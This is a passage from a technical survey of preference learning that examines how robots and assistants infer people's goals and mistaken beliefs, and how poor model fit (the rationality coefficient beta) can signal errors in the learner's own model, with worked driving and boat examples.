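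Given an estimate of T_H, the software can choose the action that produces the outcome the user expects. If she presses "left" and that button actually moves her down, the software presses the button that moves her left. In another simulation, a user had to bring a moving point to a target with keys that controlled its acceleration. She behaved as if they controlled its speed directly, so the point kept overshooting. The method recovered this misunderstanding, including her belief that the point had no inertia, and with its help she brought the point almost directly to the target.

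Reddy and colleagues then used the estimated beliefs to learn rewards from simulated users with scrambled buttons. They scored each learned reward by how much true reward a policy trained on it would collect. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users knew what the buttons did, failed to learn what they wanted. Estimating the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs from the practice tasks first and then learning the rewards. This is a strong argument for collecting some behaviour with a known goal. But the conditions were favourable, since the users' beliefs stayed the same throughout, the users chose nearly optimally given those beliefs, and the learner knew the actual dynamics.

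### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested whether the method helps real people by having 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between participants. The flags could be in any of nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random versions of the game's physics and looked for the mixture that best explained how people played alone. A further search showed that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, as one would expect if they underestimated how fast the craft would fall. The software therefore worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game and fired the thrusters to get it there.

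With assistance, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (F(1, 11) = 109.58 and 126.33, both with p < 0.0001). The craft's average speed fell by 30%. Players also rated their agreement with statements about the game on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Alone | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
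| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The software often replaced players' actions, yet players felt that the game carried out their actions at least as well as before and their intentions much better. A method that matches expected outcomes should have this effect.

The study is less informative about individual beliefs. The software assisted each player using a model fitted to earlier players' rounds, and a model fitted afterwards to the new player's own unassisted rounds was the same. So the software corrected an error the players shared. The players also need not have believed that the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that a person may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. The assistance would help either way, but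 explaining the physics would help only the players who had misunderstood it.

Reddy and colleagues also assume that a person's beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for people who have had some practice with a system but still find it unintuitive. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that related work on uncertain or suboptimal people likewise treats their policies as fixed. If the person is a beginner, such a method would blend her early mistakes with her later skill and infer beliefs she never held.

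Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, allow a person's beliefs to change. They describe her internal model by a set of numbers, θ, and learn a rule for how θ changes with what she has seen and done. To make the calculation feasible, they approximate the physics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic. A robot can then use the rule to choose actions that teach her. In a user study, this helped participants learn to control a robot arm better. The robot needs to know the correct θ to teach it, so a robot with a wrong model of its own arm would try to teach her that wrong model.

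### Estimating goals and beliefs together

Often no practice tasks are available, because nobody knows what the person wants in any of them. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate the reward and the beliefs together, from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that a person works out what she thinks the robot should do, given her own reward and the dynamics she believes in, and then rates the robot by how well it matches. For a sequence of n actions,

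rating = highest possible rating × (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

where P₁ is the probability that her expected policy gives to the robot's first action, and so on. Their method starts with a prior over rewards and a prior over beliefs, and searches for the combination that best accounts for the ratings.

In their simulation, one corner of a grid was worth 5 and another −5. The simulated rater wrongly thought that the action "up" moved the robot down and that "down" moved it up. The errors below are distances from the rater's true reward and beliefs, so lower is better:

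| Method | Error in reward | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 0.06 |
| Another method that estimates both | 16.43 | 0.38 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming that the rater knows the true dynamics | 26.72 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, with the same assumption | 23.32 | 0.56 |

The two methods that assumed correct beliefs converged on preferences opposite to the true ones. When the valuable corner is at the top, for example, a rater who has "up" and "down" reversed wants the robot to go up, so he approves when it chooses "down". A learner that assumes he understands the controls will infer that he wants the robot at the bottom. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the reward, because a rater who has two controls reversed behaves very differently from one who understands them.

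Gong and Zhang found a similar reversal with real people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella would keep it dry but might make it spill the coffee. Twelve people rated seven demonstrations by a humanoid robot, and twelve rated the same seven by a mobile robot. Gong and Zhang had set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill, but before seeing the demonstrations, people expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The method recovered both differences from the ratings alone. When it assumed that people knew the true dynamics, it estimated that they cared less about the humanoid getting wet than about the mobile robot getting wet.

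This supports the simulation only weakly. Of the 40 people recruited, 24 gave usable answers, and the difference in expected spilling was barely significant (p = 0.047). The participants also had to judge the robots by appearance alone, and the experimenters decided which robot would really spill more. The study shows that a plausible guess about a robot can reverse what a learner infers, but not how often people's guesses are wrong in this way.

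Estimating a person's rewards and beliefs together again raises the problem identified by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Gong and Zhang reply that the theorem applies when the learner does not know how rewards and beliefs produce behaviour, whereas their method assumes that the learner does know. They are right about the theorem, but they grant that several combinations of reward and belief may still fit the ratings, so their priors must help choose between them.

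In a single column of squares, a person who wants the robot at the top but thinks the controls are reversed will favour "down" from every square, and so will a person who wants it at the bottom and understands the controls. They differ at most in how strongly they favour it. A prior that people usually understand the controls would then lead the learner to the wrong explanation for the confused person. A full grid provides more information, and there Gong and Zhang's method found the right answer. A practice task would resolve the ambiguity, because if the learner knows that the person is trying to get the robot to the top, pressing "down" can only mean that the person has misunderstood the controls.

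Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened. In an early RLHF experiment, people sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand because it seemed on video to be grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing the approval to what the evaluator believed she saw, so that the robot learns to grasp the ball. They describe each behaviour by a list of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. To model the evaluator's score, they multiply how strongly she believes each feature is present by how much she values it, then add up the results.

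If the learner knows what the evaluator believes about every video, and her beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur, it can work out how much she would value any behaviour. But if she mistakes every hovering hand for a grasping one, her scores give no information about how she values hovering. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent her true beliefs and values and still meets the coverage condition, and they suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems.

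### A wind missing from the learner's model

Gong and Zhang's method, like that of Reddy and colleagues, relies on the true dynamics, and Lang and Forré's learner needs accurate information about what the robot hand did. Outside the laboratory, a learner has only T_L, so it treats any difference between T_L and the person's beliefs as her mistake. Gong and Zhang remark that the simplest way to use an estimate of a person's bias is to tell her about it, but if T_L is wrong and she is right, the learner would be telling her about a bias she doesn't have.

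Suppose that the driver crosses the river in a small boat, with software that helps her steer. Let x be the boat's position in metres to the right of a straight line across the river. Her steering, u, moves the boat sideways by up to 2 metres a second, with negative numbers to the left. A steady wind also pushes it 1 metre to the right every second. She can feel the wind, but the software's model does not include it:

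- The real boat: x′ = x + u + 1
- What she believes: x′ = x + u + 1
- The software's model: x′ = x + u

On practice trips, the software is given her destination. She steers left at 1 metre a second to go straight across, and makes the same leftward correction on every other course. The software correctly infers that she expects the boat to move 1 metre further to the right each second than the software's model predicts. Because it treats that model as correct, it concludes that she misunderstands the controls.

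She then sets out for a landing directly opposite, without telling the software where she is going, and again steers left at 1 metre a second. Using its estimate of her beliefs, the software correctly infers that she wants to go straight across. Under its own model, the steering that achieves this is u = 0, so it steers straight ahead and the boat drifts to the right. After a 60-second crossing, she is 60 metres from the landing she would have reached on her own. The software inferred both her goal and her beliefs correctly, but it took the wrong action because it treated her model as the mistaken one when the mistake was in its own.

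The action-intent prior would make the misdiagnosis more specific, because it assumes that she expects only effects that some setting of the controls can produce in the software's model. The software would therefore infer that she steers left when she means to go straight. It could not represent the possibility that she is allowing for wind.

The software's correct inference about her goal may not last either. When she notices the drift, she will probably steer harder to the left. If she steers at 2 metres a second, the software will infer that she expects to move left at 1 metre a second, and will steer left at that rate. The wind cancels this, so the boat holds a straight course, but the software now wrongly infers that she wants to land further to the left.

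Now suppose that the wind stopped an hour ago, but she has not noticed and still steers left to allow for it. She behaves on the practice trips exactly as before, so the software reaches the same conclusions and again steers straight ahead. This time it is right, and it keeps her from landing 60 metres too far to the left.

A simpler program, which assumed that her beliefs matched its own model, would take her steering at face value in both cases:

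| The software | Goal it infers | How it steers | If the wind is real | If she only imagines the wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that she shares its model | A landing to the left | Left | She reaches her landing | She lands 60 metres to the left |
| Estimates her beliefs | The landing opposite | Straight ahead | She lands 60 metres to the right | She reaches her landing |

Each program goes wrong in one of the two cases, and by the same distance. If these were the only possibilities, estimating her beliefs would help on average only if she were wrong about the wind more often than the software was. The experiments with simulated users and Lunar Lander could not reveal the error that estimating beliefs causes when the software is wrong, because the learner's model of the dynamics was always correct. The simpler program has a hidden problem too, since its estimate of her goal is wrong.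 If somebody added the wind to its model and it then steered to that goal by itself, it would land her in the wrong place.

Software with a fixed model would not be able to tell from the person's steering that its model is wrong, because the beliefs it has attributed to her predict that steering perfectly. A record of the boat's positions would reveal the wind within seconds. Reddy and colleagues allow for learning the real dynamics separately, but nothing in their method prompts the software to do so when it disagrees with the person. Some other methods, such as *RENEW*, let people's judgments revise the learner's model of the dynamics.

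## Treating poor fit as a warning about the learner's model

Sometimes none of the explanations a preference learner can consider fits a person's behaviour well. One sign of this is a low rationality coefficient, β. A low β usually means that the person chooses erratically, but a sensible person will also look erratic if the learner's model leaves out what she is responding to. In 2018, roboticists at Berkeley began to treat a falling β as a warning that the model might be wrong.

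### A walker steps around a spill

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person is walking. The robot's model assumes that she is heading straight for a known destination. It values each possible step by

Q = −(length of the step) − (distance left to the destination afterwards)

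and puts these values into the Boltzmann formula. Suppose that she is 10 metres from her destination. At β = 10, a one-metre step sideways is about 36,000 times less likely than a one-metre step forward. At β = 0.05, it is only about 5% less likely. One sideways step is therefore strong evidence against a high β.

After every step she takes, the robot updates its probabilities for about ten values of β. It gives older evidence less weight, so its confidence can recover when she becomes predictable again. When β is low, the forecast of where she will be spreads out in all directions, and the robot must give her more room to keep the estimated chance of a collision below 1%. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" because it tracks how well the model is currently predicting her.

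The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing a robot that adjusted β with two that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a destination the robot knew, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill the robot did not know about, the robot that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the walker and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to a destination missing from the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β was several seconds faster.

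In the coffee spill example, the walker is right and the quadcopter's map is wrong. The quadcopter handled this well without working out which of them was wrong, because giving her more room would also have been sensible if she had only been wandering. A navigation assistant has no response that suits both cases, since it should correct a mistaken driver but follow a well-informed one. The quadcopter also became less sure where the walker would go, but it did not add the spill to its map.

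In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues likewise adjust a robot's confidence in its forecasts to their current accuracy. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applied the idea to a neural network that predicts traffic. In one scene, a car approaches a junction at 21 metres a second with the right of way, and another car pulls out early. The cars around the second car stay behind the stop line, so the network predicts that it will too. With the confidence estimate, the approaching car detected the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line. Without it, the car did so at 5.83 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to make this kind of inference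 faster.

### Inferring an objective and a confidence together

A robot avoiding a pedestrian only has to predict her, but a preference learner also has to decide what to learn from behaviour it cannot explain. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues propose that it infer the person's objective and β together. Their robot describes each path x of its arm by features, such as the cup's distance from the table. An objective θ is a set of weights on these features, which gives every path a cost:

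P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of x under θ)

They fix the overall size of the weights so that β values are comparable across objectives. In their experiments with demonstrations, the robot considered 19 objectives and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the 171 combinations.

If a demonstration fits one of the objectives, the robot assigns most of the probability to that objective with a high β. If it fits none of them, the probability shifts to the lowest values of β for every objective. When β is close to zero, all paths are about equally likely whatever the person wants, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's estimate of her objective, θ. The robot can also stop and ask for clarification when β is below a threshold for every objective.

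This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while somebody is pushing its arm. For corrections, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore compare the actual push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how much she minds the effort. Suppose that the robot's model includes only height above the table, k is 2 and λ is 1. If she pushes the arm down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.5, β̂ is 4, because nearly all of her effort went into changing the height. If her sideways force is 4, β̂ drops to about 0.06, and she was probably trying to change something other than height. The robot uses earlier pushes whose purpose was known to estimate how likely a push with this β̂ is to concern a feature in its model. The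 higher that probability, the more the robot changes its weights.

### Coffee, a laptop and a missing feature

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with a high β from each of ten demonstrations. It also inferred the right objective from all twelve together, but with a β of about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration, because two people had come too close to the laptop.

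People also demonstrated keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot's model had no feature for that distance. The robot then spread its probability almost evenly over all the objectives, mostly at the lowest values of β. Combining the twelve demonstrations moved even more of the probability to those values.

Another twelve people each pushed the arm once per run to change its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues calculated β̂ for these pushes, varying which features were on the robot's list. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the known features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

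In the final study, twelve participants corrected a robot that was learning as it went. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it had no feature for the fault. Regret measured the distance between the features of the robot's path and those of the path participants were supposed to teach. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β led to lower regret than a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.9991), though a study this small could miss a slight increase in regret. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task or understanding what they wanted. One would expect this, since the robot had avoided unintended learning but had still not learned what participants were trying to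 teach.

These experiments are good evidence that β can reveal a missing objective when the robot has only a few features. But the robot responded to the unexplained push by learning little from it, which it should also do if the person's hand had slipped. Treating β as confidence in the model makes a practical difference only if the robot then tries to fix the model.

### When a wrong explanation fits well

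The warning fails when a feature in the robot's model happens to vary with the one it lacks. In another round of demonstrations, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and these left β low for every objective. With all twelve demonstrations combined, the robot was less confident but still slightly favored the laptop objective.

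Giving the robot more possible objectives reduces the chance that it lacks the right one, but increases the chance that a wrong one will fit. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on detecting that the right objective is missing. A flexible learner needs many varied examples, because a wrong objective may fit any one of them but is unlikely to fit them all. A model as large as Google's route planner would presumably give few warnings through poor fit.

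A poor fit can also be a false alarm. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually. The robot's feature summed the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path under that feature dropped straight to the table and then moved along just above it. A single natural demonstration left the robot's estimate of what the person wanted uncertain, even though the robot had the right feature. With all twelve demonstrations, it found the right objective.

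Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues say that their approach cannot distinguish a missing objective from a fault in the Boltzmann model of how people choose. A low β by itself also doesn't rule out that the person really is erratic. Ghosal and colleagues propose calibrating on known goals, which could help check this. They used four reward functions, with five responses to each. If someone is reliable when pursuing a known goal but seems erratic when pursuing her own, there is some reason to suspect that the learner's list of objectives is at fault, provided that its world model is right.

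### Adding features, asking, and handing back control

Later methods use the warning to repair the list of objectives. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), the robot asks for help when a correction gives it a low β. The person teaches the missing feature by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above the laptop outward. Every point on this path should have more of the feature than the points after it, so an average path of 39 points provides 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then learns from the correction it could not explain earlier.

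In tests on a real arm, an expert taught the robot one missing feature in each of three tasks. The learned rewards were more accurate than those of a neural network trained on full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and rewards built on them were still more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study did not test whether someone who grabs a robot's arm can work out which feature the robot lacks. The researchers also note that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract to teach this way.

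*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to people who teach a robot each feature separately before teaching it how to combine them. But asking for features is not always the best remedy. The method in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) did better than feature teaching when one or more features were missing, in tests on a real arm with a simulated teacher.

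A robot that shares control with a person can also let go. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied people steering a robot arm with a keyboard while the robot guesses their goal and helps. Ordinary assistance calculates how probable each known goal is relative to the others, which conceals a poor fit. If a movement has a likelihood of one in a million under one goal and one in a billion under the only other, the robot will be 99.9% sure of the first, though neither explains the movement. Zurek and colleagues instead estimate β separately for each goal:

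β̂ = (steps so far × dimensions of movement) / (2 × extra cost)

The extra cost is how much worse the person's path is than the best path to that goal, assuming she finishes as well as possible from where she is. Her share of the control is 1/β̂, capped at 1, using the β̂ for the most likely goal. Her command therefore gets a quarter of the weight when β̂ is 4, and she has full control when β̂ is 1 or below.

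Eleven people tried this in a simulator. When the robot knew the goal, the method was about as good as ordinary assistance, and people made smaller errors with less effort than when they steered alone. When they wanted to reach a goal the robot did not know, or to pour from a cup, which it did not know how to do, ordinary assistance pulled the arm toward the wrong place. The new method gave them control, which reduced effort (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005) compared with ordinary assistance. They then demonstrated each new task five times. After learning from these demonstrations, the robot reduced the effort of both tasks compared with steering alone and made the pouring movement more efficient.

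Zurek and colleagues warn that a person who pursues a known goal extremely erratically could seem to be doing something new. Handing back control is a fairly safe response to that ambiguity, because the person can still finish the task. However, someone who relies on the assistance would lose it when she needed it most.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β. Suppose somebody carries coffee past a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. In their model, a feature affects her behaviour only through its weight multiplied by its β, so the demonstrations look the same if either is zero. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if she were controlling them, and a language model helps it focus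 on the ones people are likely to care about. It then tells her which feature it is unsure of and asks her to demonstrate again with that feature in mind.

Twelve people tried this with a real arm. All knew that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people what it would do. The gain depended on the robot giving extra weight to the named feature when it learned from the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were not significant.

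Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred it, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred the plain request. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results show the value of a good question but not whether the robot can find the right one to ask real people.

With spoken corrections, a robot may not need to infer the fault from β. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover what the person said and proposes a new feature if they don't.

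### What a wrong map does to β

The robot-arm experiments tested missing objectives and not a wrong map. To see what joint inference would do with a wrong map, suppose that the bridge is closed, the assistant's map shows it as open, and the driver takes the long road five mornings in a row. The costs are the same as before: 3 for the long road and 1 for an open bridge, or 5 if she dislikes bridges. The assistant considers three values of β and initially gives every combination of objective and β the same probability. After five trips, its probabilities for β are:

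| Objectives the assistant can consider | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not mind bridges | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| She does not mind bridges, or she dislikes them | 4% | 33% | 63% |

The assistant gets a clear warning with one objective, but with both it gets no warning and becomes 99% sure that she dislikes bridges. An assistant that could attribute false beliefs to her would also find a good explanation and get no warning, like the boat software. The coffee spill lowered the quadcopter's confidence because its model included only destinations, and none of them explained the detour.

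A map error that comes and goes is easier to detect. In the earlier example, the bridge was closed on 70% of mornings, and the driver, who always knew when it was closed, took the long road on about 65%. If the assistant thinks she dislikes bridges, the best-fitting β is about 0.3, well below her actual β of 1. If it thinks she does not mind them, the best-fitting β is 0. Such low values might trigger a warning, depending on the threshold, but a careless driver who dislikes bridges would produce the same figures.

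Even a clear warning would not show that the assistant's map was the problem. If the assistant responded by learning less from her trips, it would keep recommending the closed bridge. If it handed back control, as Zurek and colleagues' robot does, she would get to work by the long road. If it asked her to teach it a missing feature, she might teach it to avoid the bridge. It would then predict her choices correctly and stop giving warnings, but it would have recorded the closure as her preference and would still avoid the bridge after it reopened.

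## Evidence that separates the person's error from the learner's

A low estimate of β, the parameter for how reliably a person chooses the best option, can be a sign that the learner's model is wrong, but it doesn't correct the model. Suppose a driver takes the long road when the assistant's map shows a shorter route over a bridge. If the designers also have the assistant treat people's choices as evidence about the roads, it can learn from the driver's choice that the bridge may be closed.

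### Letting choices revise the map

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, describe a learner that starts without a map. From demonstrations alone, it has to estimate the person's reward R, the dynamics the person believes in, T_H, and the true dynamics, T. The probability of a recorded trip is a product over its steps:

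P(trip) = Π P(action | state; R, T_H) × P(next state | state, action; T)

A person's actions depend on what they want and believe, and the outcomes depend on the world, so a learner with a record of both can compare them. If a driver's choices imply that she expects to be stopped at a bridge, but the record shows cars getting across, she probably has a false belief. If nobody approaches the bridge, the record contains no outcomes there, and the learner can't check its estimate of T_H.

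In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knows the true dynamics, so that T_H = T. Under this assumption, the learner can infer the dynamics from the demonstrator's choices. If somebody always walks around a forest, that is evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even if the record contains hardly any steps inside it. They tested the method on a grid made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The learner estimated 45 dynamics parameters along with the reward. It recovered the dynamics more accurately than two methods that estimated them from recorded outcomes alone, and it needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the demonstrator well. It also did better on a second satellite image. The simulated demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so the experiments could not show what happens when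 that assumption is false.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this all-or-nothing assumption with an adjustable setting, λ, for how accurate the expert's model is believed to be. Their learner chooses R and T_H to maximise the average, over recorded steps, of

log P(action | state; R, T_H) + λ log T_H(next state | state, action)

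The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain the expert's actions, and the second measures how well the same beliefs predict what happened next. When λ is near zero, the learner can attribute almost any belief to the expert if it makes her actions look sensible. When λ is high, the beliefs it attributes to her have to fit the recorded outcomes. Setting λ = 1 gives Herman and colleagues' likelihood with T_H = T. The learner then plans with the estimated beliefs, so T_H also becomes its own model, T_L.

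The second term is needed because high reward and optimistic beliefs both raise the value of an action. If an expert on a grid keeps pressing "up", the learner can explain this by giving the square above a higher reward, or by supposing that she expects "up" to carry her somewhere better. Wei and colleagues showed this on a grid of 25 squares, where a simulated expert walked from the lower left corner to the upper right. The learner expressed the reward as percentages, and the correct answer was 100% on the goal. At λ = 0.001 it put 21% on the goal and expected many impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal. At λ = 0.5 and λ = 10 it put 43% and 41% on the goal and expected fewer such moves.

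A high λ also makes the learner cautious. In situations the expert has encountered, the recorded outcomes constrain what beliefs the learner can attribute to her. Elsewhere there are no outcomes to fit, so the learner can make her choices look more sensible by assuming that the alternatives would have gone badly. Wei and colleagues show that the learner ends up planning for the worst dynamics its model allows outside the data. This is like assuming that something is wrong with a bridge because a driver who knows the roads well never uses it.

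Two versions of the method were tested in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three simulated bodies that had to learn to move. For each body, the learner received ten expert demonstrations and one of three larger sets of recorded movements, making nine settings in all. The new methods did better than the existing ones in six settings and were very close to the best in two. In the ninth, an existing method was clearly better, probably because the larger set covered few of the expert's movements, which made the worst-case planning too cautious. One of the two versions was unstable in training. These are good results for learning from a competent expert, but no expert in these tests had a false belief that could mislead the learner.

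To see the risk when the trusted person is mistaken, suppose that the assistant knows the driver does not mind bridges but has no information of its own about this one. She takes the long road five mornings in a row. As before, the long road costs 3, an open bridge 1 and a closed one 5. The assistant estimates the probability she gives to the bridge being open, then plans with that probability itself:

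| Successful crossings recorded from other cars | Estimate at λ = 1 | Estimate at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One | 21% | 71% |
| Ten | 71% | 100% |

With no recorded crossings, λ has no effect because the second term has no data. Whether she saw the barrier or misheard the radio, the assistant concludes that the bridge is closed. Her own trips will never add any crossings to the record, since she avoids the bridge. So λ gives the least protection against the false beliefs that are most likely to last. Wei and colleagues leave it to future work to find priors suited to biased demonstrators.

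### Several drivers take the long road

Watching one driver for longer could not raise the probability of a wrong map above one third, because a false belief or a dislike of bridges would produce the same behavior every morning as a closed bridge. A second driver provides new evidence because a closed bridge would affect her too, while she may not share the first driver's beliefs or tastes.

Take the priors used earlier: 85% for an ordinary driver who slipped, and 5% each for a false belief, a dislike of bridges and a wrong map. Suppose that, if the map is right, each driver's beliefs and tastes are independent of the others'. If the bridge is closed, each driver will take the long road with probability 0.88. If it is open, the probability for a driver picked at random is

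(0.85 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.88) / 0.95 ≈ 0.20

Each new driver on the long road therefore multiplies the odds of a wrong map by about 4.4:

| Different drivers, all on the long road | Wrong map, after one trip each | Wrong map, after five trips each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 33% |
| Two | 51% | 83% |
| Three | 82% | 98% |

A driver's choice of the bridge is evidence that the map is right. If three drivers have each taken the long road once and a fourth takes the bridge, the probability that the map is wrong drops from 82% to 40%.

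This reasoning fails when people share the same misinformation. Drivers left the A9 while it was open because Google Maps showed it as closed. A rival service with a correct map would have recorded one driver after another turning off, and the calculation above would soon have given a probability close to 1 that its map was wrong.

Suppose instead that the 5% for a false belief stands for a single false report that reaches every driver. The probability of a wrong map is still 19% after one driver, then 38% after two and 47% after three, and it can never pass 50%. The closure and the false report predict the same choices from everyone, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. If the designers thought a wrong map five times as likely as a false report, the limit would be 83%.

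Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make a similar point about the theorem that a large jury of competent, independent jurors is almost sure to be right. The theorem requires that nothing later than the facts themselves be a common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the jurors usually vote on one shared body of evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, adding jurors won't reveal it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. If r is the correlation between voters, the result of a vote by n of them is only as steady as one by

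n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Odds Law* also proves that a shared influence does no lasting harm if it only adds noise and never makes the voters more likely to be wrong than right. A false traffic report does make them more likely to be wrong.

People often overlook this kind of dependence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people systematically counted information from a common source twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines the same mistake in people who combine an AI's advice with their own view. When the person and the AI rely on largely the same evidence, the person with advice always does worse than the better of the two would alone. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it took drivers' choice of a bridge as confirming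 its map when they were following its directions. It does get new evidence when they reach the other side.

### Five ways to find out more

Suppose that one driver's trips have left the assistant with a false belief, a dislike of bridges and a wrong map as equally likely explanations. It could gather more evidence in at least five ways:

| What the assistant does | She wrongly thinks the bridge is closed | She dislikes bridges | The map is wrong |
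|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the river | The bridge is open | The bridge is open | The bridge is closed |
| Watches her arrive at the bridge | She is surprised, then crosses | She is not surprised and turns away | She is not surprised and cannot cross |
| Watches a trip on which only speed matters to her | Long road | Bridge | Long road |
| Tells her that the bridge is open | She switches to the bridge | She stays on the long road | She objects, or goes and gets stuck |
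| Asks her why she takes the long road | "It's closed" | "I don't like it" | "It's closed" |

The most direct way to test the map is to look at the bridge. The probability that the map is wrong would fall from 33% to 3% if a camera that is right 95% of the time showed the bridge open, and rise to 90% if it showed the bridge closed. The test is weaker if its source shares data with the map. A traffic feed drawn from the same outdated database, for example, would repeat the map's error. Even if the bridge is open, the assistant can't tell whether the person has a false belief about it or dislikes it.

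The commuter's reaction at the bridge could separate all three explanations, if she ever went there. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they worked out the rules of new puzzle games. In 144 playthroughs, players accepted 15 conclusions that conflicted with how the games worked, and later corrected 11. One player thought a shape had to enter another before its length could change, but took back that explanation after finding that clicking its white endpoint was enough. So people do correct false beliefs when they see what happens, and an observer can often tell. But a commuter who thinks a bridge is closed has no reason to test that belief the way puzzle players test theirs. Reactions can also be ambiguous, as when the people watching Stiber and colleagues' coffee robot also reacted to their phones.

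Routine data cleaning can remove this evidence. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* discarded trips that contained loops. This is a sensible way to improve the data, but a loop may also come from a driver who met a barrier and turned back.

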